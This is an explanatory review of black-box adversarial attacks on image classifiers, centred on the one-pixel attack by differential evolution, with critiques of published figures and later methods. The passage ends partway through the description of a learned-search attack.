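# Black-Box Adversarial Attacks from Labels or Probabilities, Including Single-Pixel Attacks by Differential Evolution

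## Classifiers, small changes and what an attacker can see

In a black-box adversarial attack, an attacker with no access to a machine-learning model's inner workings slightly alters an input so that the model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) dates the first demonstration on convolutional neural networks, then the standard design for image recognition, to 2013, but some researchers trace the field to attacks on email spam filters in 2004. The best-known black-box attack changes a single pixel.

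### From pixels to a label

A classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, with one number for each grey pixel or three for each colour pixel (red, green and blue). Image files usually store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers often divide them by 255 so that 0 means dark and 1 means full brightness. The network combines the numbers layer by layer, using parameters learned in training, and produces one raw score per class, called a logit. The softmax then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total. The resulting values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat them as class probabilities. The classifier's label is the class with the highest probability.

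For example, a model with three classes, cat, dog and bus, might give a photograph of a cat the logits 4, 3 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 20.1 and 2.7, which sum to 77.4, so the probabilities are 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035, and the label is "cat".

The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, here 0.705 − 0.260 = 0.445. It is positive when the model is right and negative when the model is wrong. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the winning label changes. Some pictures lie much farther from it than others. In *BlackboxBench*, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) ran 29 query-based attacks and found that some pictures were never misclassified, or only after many attempts. When they plotted the surroundings of these pictures, the boundary was far away.

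An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model which classified the original correctly now gives a wrong answer. The difference between the changed input and the original is the perturbation. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, give the case of a network that recognises a tiger cat and, after slight changes to the pixel values, answers "bus". (They use "adversarial" a little more loosely, for any change that flips the model's decision, even where a person might agree with the new label.)

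An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. A targeted attack is harder because it must produce one class chosen in advance. The quantity to push below zero is then the highest score among the other classes minus the score of the chosen class. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) counted a targeted attack as a failure if the picture ended up in a wrong class other than the chosen one.

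### Three measures of a small change

The literature mostly uses three measures of the size of a change to an image. L0 size is the number of pixels changed. L2 size is the straight-line length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. L∞ size is the largest change to any single value.

Suppose a greyscale picture has nine pixels, one at 0.1 and the rest at 0.5. An attacker could change only the dark pixel, raising it to 0.9, or raise all nine by 0.05.

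| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel from 0.1 to 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| All nine pixels up by 0.05 | 9 | 0.15 | 0.05 |

By L0 the single-pixel change is as small as a change can be. By L∞ it is sixteen times the size of the other.

The measures differ more in real pictures. In a colour picture of 32 × 32 pixels, turning one black pixel white gives an L2 size of √3, or 1.73. Shifting every one of the picture's 3,072 values by 8 steps out of 255 gives 1.74. The two changes are almost the same size in L2, but their L0 sizes are 1 and 1,024, and their L∞ sizes are 1 and 0.03. For L0, Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once, however many of its three values differ, and most of the single-pixel literature makes sense only under that rule. They also made an ImageNet network misclassify pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change nobody can see.

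None of the three measures accurately captures what people notice, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. A single white pixel on a dark coat may be easy to see, even though L0 is only 1. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) warns that a model can be robust to changes spread over the whole picture but much less robust to changes in a few places, which the available benchmarks do not test.

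### Four positions for the attacker

A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and so can compute its gradient, the list of rates at which an output changes as each input value changes. Suppose the cat model takes nine-pixel pictures and the margin changes at a rate of 0.6, up or down, for each pixel. The attacker can use the gradient to find which direction lowers the margin for every pixel at once, then move each pixel by 0.05 in that direction. Each change alone is too small to matter, but together they should lower the margin by about 9 × 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.27.

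The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest white-box attacks, does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here x is the original picture, ε is the permitted L∞ size of the change, and ∇L is the gradient of the loss L, which grows as the model gives the correct class less probability. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the step may fail. In the example, it leaves the margin at about 0.175 and the label at "cat". Later attacks repeat the step, recomputing the gradient each time.

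An attacker without the model's parameters has to rely on queries. A query consists of one input submitted to the model and the answer received. Suppose a small change lowers the cat logit from 4 to 3.9. The table shows what each attacker learns.

| Attacker | Original picture | After the small change |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | Logits 4, 3, 1, plus all parameters and the gradient | Logits 3.9, 3, 1, plus the new gradient |
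| Score-based | cat 0.705, dog 0.260, bus 0.035 | cat 0.684, dog 0.278, bus 0.038 |
| Score-based, top score only | cat 0.705 | cat 0.684 |
| Label-only | cat | cat |
| Surrogate | Nothing from the target; the answer and gradient of the attacker's own model | The same |

A score-based attacker, who reads the probabilities or other scores, can tell that the change helped and keep it. With enough such comparisons, the attacker can estimate the gradient or guide a search that doesn't use gradients. Optimising a function using only its values is called zeroth-order optimisation.

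In the label-only setting, also called decision-based or hard-label, an attacker who sees "cat" twice has learned almost nothing. Small changes far from the boundary leave the label the same, so a label-only attack usually starts from a picture that the model already gets wrong and moves it towards the original for as long as the answer stays wrong. Zheng and colleagues describe this as nearly the opposite of a score-based attack, which starts from the clean picture and tries to cross the boundary while keeping the change within a fixed size.

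In the remaining position, the attacker builds or downloads a surrogate model, attacks it using its gradient, and submits the result to the real target. The result often fools the target too, even when the two networks differ in design, a property known as transferability. Writers disagree about how to classify such attacks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) treats them as a third kind of black-box attack that needs no contact with the target. But in the original version, as Mahmood and Rathbun describe it, the attacker first queried the target to label the surrogate's training pictures, and *HopSkipJumpAttack*, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), classes surrogate attacks as label-only. Some of the strongest recent methods combine surrogates with queries, using the surrogate to suggest directions and the queries to correct them. The official taxonomy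 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, has a single class for black-box evasion attacks. Evasion means fooling a model that is already trained.

Researchers also disagree about which setting is realistic. Brendel and colleagues justified label-only attacks by arguing that real applications rarely reveal scores. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, argue that most public prediction services return scores for only the few most likely classes, which is neither of the two settings researchers usually study. They found only one attack designed for this setting. When they adapted a strong score-based attack to use only the top score, an existing label-only attack mostly outperformed it, so the value of extra information depends on how well an attack uses it.

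### The pictures

Three public collections recur in nearly all the experiments.

| Dataset | Content | Picture size | Values per picture | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, grey | 28 × 28 | 784 | 10 |
| CIFAR-10 | Animals and vehicles, colour | 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 10 |
| ImageNet | Photographs, colour | Varies; 299 × 299 is one common setting | 268,203 at 299 × 299 | 1,000 in the usual test |

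The full ImageNet has more than 14 million pictures in about 20,000 categories, but attack papers use the 1,000-class version and commonly test on 1,000 pictures, one per class. That sample seems large enough, since Zheng and colleagues drew five such sets at random and the average results hardly changed.

Image size and the number of classes both affect how to interpret a result. One pixel is about a thousandth of a CIFAR-10 picture and about a ninety-thousandth of an ImageNet picture at 299 × 299. An untargeted success can mean less when there are more classes. ImageNet has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may only swap one for the other.

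### Success rates and query counts

The success rate is the share of attacked images for which the attack finds an adversarial example within its limits. Researchers normally attack only images that the model already classifies correctly, and *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes this condition in its formula. Otherwise, any untargeted attack on a model with 80% accuracy would have a 20% success rate without changing a single image. The query count is the number of queries the attack makes for an image, and papers report its mean, its median or both.

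An attack's success rate depends on the limits it has to keep within. Mahmood and Rathbun separate three conditions that a paper may or may not impose: the label must be wrong, the queries must stay under a cap, and the change must stay under a given size. They compare two score-based attacks on the same ImageNet network. The reported success rate was 92.2% for the Square Attack and 100% for ZO-ADMM, but only the Square Attack had to keep within a size limit, so the higher figure is not evidence that ZO-ADMM is stronger. Of the fourteen query-based attacks in their survey, only two were reported to succeed under all three conditions.

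Changing only the size limit can move the same attack's success rate across most of its range. When Zheng and colleagues allowed an L∞ change of 1/255, no score-based attack had a success rate above 0.31. At 32/255, every attack but one reached 1.00.

Query caps vary even more widely. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) caps its attacks at between 100 and 1,000 queries, while *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* let one of its attacks run to a million. Chen and colleagues reported that Google's image service accepted 1,800 requests a minute. At that rate, a million queries for one picture take a little over nine hours, with a fee for each query. An operator may also detect the attack by looking for repetition, since label-only attacks can need tens of thousands of nearly identical queries, according to *Enhancing Stateful Detection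 of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026).

If a label-only attack starts from a misclassified picture and has no size limit, its success rate is 100% from the start, so the useful measure is the size of the change left after a given number of queries. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) therefore recommends reporting size instead of success for attacks without a size limit, and plotting success against size for the rest. Many papers still give only a single point. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) points out that some papers report success at a fixed size and others the median size, which makes the results hard to compare. Single points can also mislead about defences. When Scionis and colleagues re-ranked published CIFAR-10 defences at L2 sizes other than the benchmark's own, 17 of them moved by five places or more.

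### What different studies can establish

A successful laboratory attack proves that an adversarial example of that size exists for that picture and model. A failed attack proves much less, because a better search might have found one. Carlini and Wagner explain that attacks give an upper bound on a model's robustness, while formal proof gives a lower bound but takes far more effort. When there are few enough possible changes, a researcher can try them all. For example, a grey 28 × 28 picture with 256 brightness levels has 784 × 255 = 199,920 single-pixel variants, which a computer can check exhaustively. Mathematical analysis addresses why small changes and few queries should be enough for models that meet its assumptions. Researchers need to test real services to find out whether an attack works despite fees, rate limits and unknown image processing, and the results apply only to the service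 as it was when tested.

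## Single-pixel attacks by differential evolution: the first experiments

Researchers first looked for vulnerable pixels at random. *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks* (Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan, 2016) changed one randomly chosen pixel at a time and checked whether the network still gave the right label. It then replaced random selection with a search that changed about thirty pixels. A year later, a group at Kyushu University returned to changing a single pixel and used differential evolution to find it.

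### Random pixels and a greedy search

Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan called a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the picture. For each picture, they made half as many random draws as there were pixels (512 for a CIFAR-10 picture) and tested each drawn pixel separately. They ran this on 1,000 random test pictures from each dataset, leaving out those the network already got wrong. The test needs only the winning label, so it was a label-only attack.

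Their networks took normalised pictures, whose colour values can be negative or positive instead of ranging from 0 to 255. The attack replaced each of the pixel's three values with a number *p*, keeping the original sign. With *p* = 5, for example, a pixel with values (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) becomes (5, −5, 5). The experiments used *p* = 1, 5, 10 and 100.

At *p* = 100, almost 80% of the randomly chosen pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures were critical. But a value of 100 is far outside the range of real colours, and an ordinary image file can't contain it. The result is therefore only weak evidence about pictures that an attacker could submit to a service, though it is good evidence about how these networks handle impossible inputs. The attack sometimes worked at *p* = 1, where changing one pixel changed the predicted label from automobile to truck in one picture and from cat to dog in another.

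Changing random pixels worked less often on MNIST and on STL-10, a set of 96 × 96 colour pictures. Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan suggest that this is because most pixels in an MNIST picture belong to the empty background, and because one pixel matters less in a larger picture. On ImageNet they changed 50 random pixels at once.

To stay within the range of real colours, they turned to a greedy local search, which repeatedly makes whatever small change helps most at that moment:

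1. Choose a tenth of the picture's pixels at random.
2. Change each of them separately, by an exaggerated amount, and read the probability of the correct class each time.
3. Pick the five pixels that lowered this probability most and change all five in the picture, keeping every value within the valid range.
4. Stop if the label is now wrong. Otherwise, return to step 2 with the pixels in small squares, about ten pixels wide, around the five just changed.

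The search runs for at most 150 rounds, and once it has changed a pixel it leaves that pixel alone for the next 30. Step 2 amounts to measuring which pixels the output depends on most, which gives a crude estimate of the gradient. It can take up to about 500 queries a round, though overlapping squares make the usual number much smaller. (The printed pseudocode ranks the pixels in the opposite order. This looks like a slip, since the text explains that the useful pixels are the ones that lower the probability most.)

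The 2017 workshop version, *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, dropped the random-pixel experiment and ran the local search on whole test sets. Two of its CIFAR-10 targets were Network in Network (NiN) and a VGG network, both standard convolutional designs. The attack raised NiN's error rate from 16.54% to 97.89% by changing an average of about 33 of the 1,024 pixels, and VGG's from 19.79% to 97.98% by changing about 30. These error rates include pictures the networks misclassified before the attack. If those pictures stayed misclassified, the attack succeeded on about 97.5% of the correctly classified ones for both networks.

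The single-step fast gradient sign method reached error rates of 93.67% and 90.93% on the same two networks, but it changed every pixel. On ImageNet, the local search beat the fast gradient sign method on three of four VGG networks. The exception was the most accurate network, where the local search raised the error rate only from 46.40% to 72.07%, fooling the network on fewer than half of the pictures it had classified correctly.

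### The search by differential evolution

In *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017; journal version 2019), Su, Vargas and Sakurai limited the attack to one pixel and concentrated on choosing it. They wrote that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan had used single pixels only as a starting point and had no quantitative results. That fits the workshop version of that paper, which they cite, but the 2016 preprint had plotted success rates on four datasets.

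In its targeted form, the attack tries to solve this problem:

maximise f_target(x + e), subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

Here x is the original picture, e is the perturbation, f_target is the probability the network gives to the chosen wrong class, and ‖e‖₀ is the L0 size. The pixel can change to any colour, so a 32 × 32 colour picture has about 17 billion one-pixel variants (1,024 positions times 16.8 million colours), far too many to submit one by one.

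Differential evolution (DE), which Storn and Price published in 1997, is a general method for searching spaces like this. It keeps a population of candidate solutions and makes new ones by adding scaled differences between existing ones. Su and colleagues wrote each candidate as five numbers, (x, y, R, G, B): the column and row of the pixel, and its new red, green and blue values. Their search worked as follows:

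1. Create 400 random candidates. The positions are uniform over the picture, and the colours come from a normal distribution with mean 128 and standard deviation 127.
2. Apply each candidate to the original picture, submit the result to the network and record the score.
3. For each of the 400 candidates, now called parents, pick three different members of the population at random, r1, r2 and r3, and make a child: r1 + F(r2 − r3), with F = 0.5.
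4. Submit the child's picture. If the child scores better than its own parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, stopping early if the score passes a threshold.

A full run therefore takes 400 + 100 × 400 = 40,400 queries.

The step size adjusts automatically because it depends on the differences between candidates. At first the candidates are scattered over the whole picture, so the differences are large and the children land far apart. If the survivors later gather around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes fine adjustments there.

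Because each child is compared only with its own parent, one very good candidate can't immediately replace the rest of the population, so the search keeps exploring several areas. Su and colleagues argue that this makes DE less likely than gradient descent or a greedy search to get stuck at a solution that is best only in its neighbourhood.

Standard DE also includes crossover, which builds the final child by taking some of its numbers from the parent. Su and colleagues left it out. *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution* (2018), a follow-up to their work, describes the original search as using one simple kind of DE, with a constant F, without comparing it to other variants.

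The score and the stopping rule differed between experiments:

| Experiment | Score | Stops early when |
|---|---|---|
| Kaggle CIFAR-10, one run for each wrong class | Probability of the target class; higher is better | It rises above 50% |
| ImageNet, untargeted | Probability of the correct class; lower is better | It falls below 5% |

A class with more than 50% of the probability must be the predicted label, but pushing the correct class below 5% doesn't guarantee a wrong label when there are 1,000 classes, because all the others could be even lower. The ImageNet experiments therefore compared the correct class with the highest other class at the end of the run.

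### One step by hand

Suppose the search has drawn the three candidates in the first rows of this table.

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r1 | 10 | 20 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| r2 | 16 | 8 | 255 | 100 | 0 |
| r3 | 12 | 14 | 155 | 60 | 80 |
| 0.5 × (r2 − r3) | 2 | −3 | 50 | 20 | −40 |
| Child: r1 + 0.5 × (r2 − r3) | 12 | 17 | 250 | 50 | 0 |

The child specifies a strong red for the pixel in column 12, row 17. The attacker makes that change to the original picture and submits it to the model. If the target class gets a probability of 0.11 and the parent scored 0.08, the child replaces its parent.

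The paper's formula, r1 + F(r2 + r3), has a plus sign where Storn and Price have a minus sign. With the same three candidates, half the sum of r2 and r3 is (14, 11, 205, 80, 40), and the child becomes (24, 31, 405, 110, 80). Its red value of 405 is far above the maximum of 255.

The plus sign would also put more than three-quarters of the first generation of children outside the picture, which is only 32 pixels wide. Starting positions average 16.5 in each direction, so children made with the plus sign average 33. The plus sign is almost certainly a misprint, but it appears in both the November 2017 version and the final one, and a search programmed from the formula as printed will barely work.

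Even with the minus sign, a child can have values outside the valid range, and so can a starting candidate. With a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127, nearly a third of the initial colour values fall below 0 or above 255. The paper's description of the method includes no rule for handling out-of-range values, so an implementation has to add one, such as replacing each with the nearest permitted value.

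### Success rates and their conditions

Su and colleagues trained three networks on CIFAR-10: Network in Network (NiN), VGG16, and the All Convolutional Network (AllConv). For each network, they took 500 test images and ran nine targeted attacks on each image, one for each wrong class. They counted the untargeted attack on an image as a success if any of the nine succeeded.

These pictures came from a copy of CIFAR-10 on the competition website Kaggle, where the test set has 300,000 pictures. The authors inspected the pictures and found that many had been altered, for example by rotation, clipping, blurring or a few random bad pixels. They considered this more realistic than clean data. They also included pictures that the network already misclassified. In a separate experiment, they attacked only correctly classified pictures from the original CIFAR-10 test set.

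| Network | Kaggle pictures, misclassified ones included | Original pictures, correctly classified only |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 22.60% |
| NiN | 72.85% | 35.20% |
| VGG16 | 63.53% | 31.40% |

The average falls from 68% to 30%. Part of the difference comes from the misclassified pictures, for which the network already predicts one of the nine target classes before the search begins. *Understanding the One-Pixel Attack* (2019), a later study that used the same DE settings, counts an attack as successful only if the network classified the original picture correctly.

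But misclassified pictures probably can't explain the whole gap. Suppose the attack works on 22.60% of the pictures that AllConv gets right, whichever collection they come from. For the overall success rate to reach 68.71%, AllConv would have to misclassify about 60% of the Kaggle pictures before the attack. The same calculation gives 58% for NiN and 47% for VGG16. By comparison, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's NiN and VGG networks misclassified between 12% and 20% of the standard test pictures. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the alterations to the Kaggle pictures, which may have left many of them close to the decision boundary, or from the second experiment's setup, which Su and colleagues describe only as "more limited".

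The order of the networks also changes. VGG16 was the hardest of the three to fool on the Kaggle pictures and AllConv on the original ones, so the results don't support a ranking of the three designs. The right-hand column is the one that shows how vulnerable ordinary, correctly classified pictures are.

The ImageNet experiment tested the attack on 150 pictures, resized to 227 × 227 pixels, using a public version of AlexNet, a network design from 2012. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of the pictures, or about 24. With so small a sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 23%.

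The search was also much less thorough on ImageNet. The images have about 50 times as many pixels as those in CIFAR-10, but the search used the same 400 candidates and 100 generations. A full run makes enough queries to try every pixel position 39 times on CIFAR-10, but too few to try every position even once on ImageNet, so the ImageNet search may well have missed some vulnerable pixels.

Producing an adversarial picture took between 12,400 and 25,600 queries on average, depending on the network. At the request rate Chen and colleagues reported for Google's image service, this would take 7 to 14 minutes. These averages are lower than the 40,400 queries of one full run, so they probably refer to single runs. An attacker who tries all nine wrong classes on a CIFAR-10 picture would need up to nine runs.

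Each successful attack proved that one pixel was enough to change that picture's label, and that an attacker can find such a pixel by reading probabilities. The success rates give little indication of how common such pixels are in accurate modern models, because they come from three networks that the researchers trained themselves and one that was already five years old. Later experiments with pixel attacks tested this more directly.

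### How the headline figures changed

Articles about the attack quote different success rates, partly because the paper went through several versions. In the November 2017 version, Su and colleagues reported that 70.97% of pictures could be changed to at least one wrong class, with an average confidence of 97.47%. In the final version, the figures are 68.36% and 73.22%. All four figures are averages over the three CIFAR-10 networks.

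| | November 2017 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 73.80% | 68.71% |
| NiN | 73.04% | 72.85% |
| VGG16 | 66.08% | 63.53% |
| Average confidence in the wrong class | 97.47% | 73.22% |
| Maximum generations | 75 | 100 |
| Search stops when the target class exceeds | 99% | 50% |

Confidence probably fell because the stopping rule changed. In the 2017 version, the search kept improving a successful candidate until the target class passed 99% or the generations ran out. In the final version, it stopped soon after the label changed. The famous 97% is therefore mostly a result of how long the search ran, rather than a property of single-pixel attacks.

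The changed settings don't explain the lower success rates. More generations should find more adversarial pictures, and a 50% threshold is no harder to reach than a 99% one. The difference may come from retrained networks or different pictures. The earlier version describes its pictures only as the CIFAR-10 test set, while the final version specifies Kaggle's copy.

The older numbers still appear in surveys. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) gives 70.97% and 97.47%. *A Review of Adversarial Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023) gives 71.66% for NiN instead of 72.85%, which would lower the average to 67.97%. These differences are small compared with the gap between the Kaggle pictures and the original ones, which the headline percentage does not show.

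### Comparison with random search

DE is worth its complexity only if it finds pixels that guessing would miss. To test this, Su and colleagues ran a random search on the Kaggle pictures, changing one random pixel to a random colour on each try.

| Network | DE | Random search | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 68.71% | 49.70% | 19.01 |
| NiN | 72.85% | 41.72% | 31.13 |
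| VGG16 | 63.53% | 15.57% | 47.96 |

DE did better than random search on all three networks, but how much this shows depends on how many guesses the random search was allowed, and the paper gives two incompatible figures. One passage describes 100 tries per picture. Another gives 80,000 evaluations for both methods, which matches neither the 100 tries nor the 40,400 queries of a full DE run.

The two budgets lead to very different conclusions. If a share *q* of all single-pixel changes would fool the network on a given picture, the chance that *n* random tries find at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If one change in a thousand works, 100 tries succeed about 10% of the time, and 80,000 are practically certain to succeed.

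If the random search had 80,000 tries and still failed on a picture, probably fewer than about one change in 27,000 works there. When DE finds such a rare pixel with the same number of queries, the probabilities must have guided it. If the random search had only 100 tries, failure shows only that probably fewer than about one change in 33 works. DE's advantage could then come largely from making hundreds of times as many queries. The striking result would then be that 100 random guesses were enough for half the pictures on AllConv, though some of those were misclassified to begin with.

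As a second piece of evidence, Su and colleagues tracked the probability of the correct class through 100 generations for 30 random pictures on each network. It sometimes fell gradually and sometimes dropped suddenly. The average fell with every generation, which they took as a sign that the evolution was working. But DE never replaces a parent with a worse child, so the scores in its population can't get worse, and a random search that kept its best guess would also produce a falling curve. The gradual declines are somewhat better evidence because they suggest that the search was improving on earlier candidates, while a sudden drop could be a lucky guess.

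Torchattacks, an open-source library of adversarial attacks, includes a version of the single-pixel attack that by default uses 10 candidates and 10 steps, or about 120 queries per picture, compared with up to 40,400 in one of the original runs. A researcher who finds a model robust to this default attack has tested it against a far weaker search than Su and colleagues used, with a number of queries closer to that of 100 random guesses.

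### More pixels and uneven class pairs

The same search can change several pixels at once. Each extra pixel adds five numbers to a candidate, so a three-pixel candidate has 15 numbers and a five-pixel one has 25. Su and colleagues gave these results for AllConv in the November 2017 version:

| Pixels changed | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.46% | 73.8% |
| 3 | 35.52% | 82.0% |
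| 5 | 42.78% | 87.3% |

Going from one pixel to five nearly doubles the success rate of targeted attacks. The untargeted rate grows less because it was already high. An attacker who can change three pixels can also make any one-pixel change by leaving the other two alone, so the share of vulnerable pictures can't fall as the number of pixels grows. The share that a search finds might fall, because the search has to cover a much larger space.

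The targeted rates also show that success depends heavily on the target class. In the final version, the attack could change the average picture to 1.9 of the nine other classes on AllConv, 2.3 on NiN and 1.7 on VGG16. In one unusual case, it could change a picture of a dog to all nine on AllConv, using a different pixel change for each.

Some pairs of classes were much easier to attack than others. The attack often turned a cat into a dog but hardly ever into an automobile. For most pairs it worked about equally well in both directions, with a few exceptions. On NiN, for example, it easily turned ships into other classes but had trouble turning other classes into ships.

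To explain this, Su and colleagues suggest that the region of pictures that a network labels "ship" may be long and thin. Real pictures of ships would then lie close to its edge, where changing one pixel can move them outside, while changing one pixel in some other picture would rarely move it inside. This is a conjecture, as they didn't measure the region's shape directly. The exceptions also differed between networks (on AllConv the uneven class was deer), so they concluded that an attacker would find the exceptions hard to exploit. The 500 pictures were divided among ten classes, which left only about 50 attempts for each pair, so chance could account for some of the unevenness.

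A common explanation of adversarial examples was that many tiny changes add up to a large effect, as in the fast gradient sign method. Su and colleagues also argued that this accumulation might not be necessary, since they had changed only one pixel. Their results show that an attack needn't spread its changes over the picture. But they placed no limit on the colour change, and a large change to one pixel can be as big in L2 distance as a slight change to all of them. Their attack therefore does not explain why changes that are tiny in every pixel also work.

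### The untested claim about models without a gradient

Su and colleagues list flexibility among the advantages of their method, saying that it can attack networks that are not differentiable, meaning those with no usable gradient. Their reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because DE only compares output values and can run without a gradient. They cite the example of SUNA, a design that Vargas had published with another colleague, in which an evolutionary process builds the network's structure as well as its parameters.

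However, they didn't attack SUNA or any other non-differentiable model. All four of their targets were ordinary convolutional networks, whose gradients a white-box attacker could have used.

DE can run without a gradient but still fail, because it needs scores that differ between candidates. If a model's probabilities changed only in steps, for instance when a pixel value crossed some threshold, most single-pixel changes would leave the score unchanged. A child that ties with its parent gives the search no direction, so DE would be little better than random guessing until a candidate happened to cross a threshold.

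An early version of the paper describes a similar situation. Su and colleagues found that a trained network sometimes gave one class a probability of exactly 1 and all the others 0, so they could not calculate a gradient. They reported that a few generations of DE were enough to overcome this problem. The result is encouraging, but the network was still an ordinary differentiable one with extremely confident outputs. The output of a model built from hard thresholds could stay flat over much larger areas, and the paper has no experiment on such a model.

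## Later experiments with one or a few pixels

Later experiments replaced the search method, allowed more pixels, and moved to larger pictures and newer networks. Su and colleagues began this work themselves in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, changing five pixels at once and penalising changes that a person might notice.

### Five pixels and a penalty for visible changes

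When an attack changes only one pixel, that pixel often gets a colour that stands out. With five pixels, each can change less. The attack was untargeted, and it scored each candidate as follows:

score = 0.25 × P + 0.75 × C

P is the probability of the correct class. C measures visibility by adding up the average changes to a pixel's red, green and blue values and dividing the total by 256. Lower scores are better.

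With so much weight on C, the search can discard a successful attack. Suppose one candidate cuts the correct class's probability to 5% by changing each colour value by 20 steps on average, and scores 0.188. Another changes each value by only 5 steps and scores 0.171, but leaves the correct class at 51%, so the label is still right. The search keeps the second candidate because it has the lower score.

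The stopping rule was also too strict. The search stopped early only if a score fell below 0.007, which would require an average change of less than one step per colour value. The runs went on to the limit of about 40,000 queries.

Su and colleagues compared variants of DE on AllConv. They tried three values of the scale factor F and nine crossover settings for copying positions or colours from the parent. Success rates ranged from 70.63% to 72.29%. With 500 pictures, chance can move a rate by about two percentage points, so no variant proved better at fooling the network. A smaller F made the changes less visible. The average change fell from 25.71 steps per colour value at F = 0.9 to 20.32 at F = 0.1.

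They then ran two settings on all four networks:

| Network | Success at F = 0.5 | Average change | Success at F = 0.1 | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllConv | 72.29% | 24.64 | 71.86% | 20.44 |
| Network in Network | 78.24% | 18.99 | 77.64% | 14.76 |
| VGG16 | 61.28% | 24.62 | 56.49% | 22.98 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 26.69% | 6.19 | 31.87% | 2.36 |

The paper's abstract combines the CIFAR-10 success rates for F = 0.5 with the smaller changes for F = 0.1, but no single setting achieved both.

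On AllConv, the five-pixel attack did no better than the one-pixel attack had in the earlier experiments, and much worse than the 87.3% that the five-pixel attack had reached without a penalty. The penalty probably explains much of the gap, but the 87.3% also came from nine targeted runs per picture instead of one untargeted run.

The five-pixel attack's success rate on AlexNet was about twice the 16% for one pixel. AlexNet's original predictions for the pictures it succeeded on probably had low confidence. The winning wrong class had an average probability of only 14.88%, and changing five of 51,529 pixels by an average of 2.36 steps out of 255 is unlikely to overturn a confident prediction.

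### Replacing differential evolution

DE uses many of its queries to maintain a varied population. Zhou, Agrawal and Manocha (2022), in *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, replaced DE with simulated annealing, which keeps a single candidate. At each step, the algorithm makes a random change to the candidate and submits the result. It always accepts an improvement, and it accepts with probability e^(−ΔE/T) a change that makes the score worse by ΔE. The "temperature" T starts high and falls over time. If the score gets worse by 0.1, for example, it accepts the change 37% of the time at T = 0.1 but less than 1% of the time at T = 0.02. The algorithm therefore explores widely at first and later accepts little except improvements. Zhou and colleagues used a more elaborate version of the same principle.

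The attack changed 25 pixels, despite the paper's title. It targeted ResNet-18, a standard network trained on ImageNet, with a limit of 15,000 queries per picture. The network classified 83 of the 100 test pictures correctly before the attack. It still classified 72 correctly after an attack with the DE implementation in the Torchattacks library, but only 11 to 13 after simulated annealing (the paper's tables differ). DE therefore succeeded on about 13% of the 83 pictures, and simulated annealing on 84% to 87%.

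The paper's average of 829 queries per successful DE attack is misleadingly low because it includes pictures that the network already misclassified before the attack. The paper's averages add up exactly if DE had 28 successes, and 17 of those must be such pictures.

The difference between the two methods is too large to be chance, but it doesn't show that DE is always weaker. Zhou and colleagues give no population size for DE, so they may have used the library's weak default of 10 candidates. They suggest that simulated annealing works better with whole-number positions and colours, and that using a population wastes queries on unimportant parts of the picture.

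They also tried starting the search from pixels that another attack, StrAttack, had marked as important. This lowered the average number of queries over all pictures from 4,096 to 3,598, and the network's remaining accuracy from 13% to 11%. The query averages are more consistent with a starting figure of 17% than 13%, so the benefit may have been larger. They counted only five queries for each map of important pixels. An attacker can't tell from five sets of scores which of some 50,000 pixels matter, so the map presumably relied on gradients, which a black-box attacker doesn't have. The results from random starting points are therefore a safer guide to what such an attacker could do.

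### Learning the order in which to try pixels

DE and simulated annealing both start their search from scratch on every picture. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2023), in *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs*, asked whether an attacker could learn a good search order once and reuse it. Their one-pixel attack, OPPSLA, works in two stages.

The learning stage needs a target classifier and a set of training pictures:

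1. Start with a sketch, which is a short search program with some of its conditions left blank.
2. Fill in the blanks with conditions about the picture's pixels and the classifier's output. A condition might, for instance, check whether the last attempt lowered the probability of the correct class, and the program could then try nearby pixels sooner.
3. Run the program on the training pictures and count its queries.
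4. Change the conditions at random and compare the new program with the old one, favouring programs that need fewer queries. The method is modelled on the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which sometimes accepts a worse option so that it doesn't get stuck.

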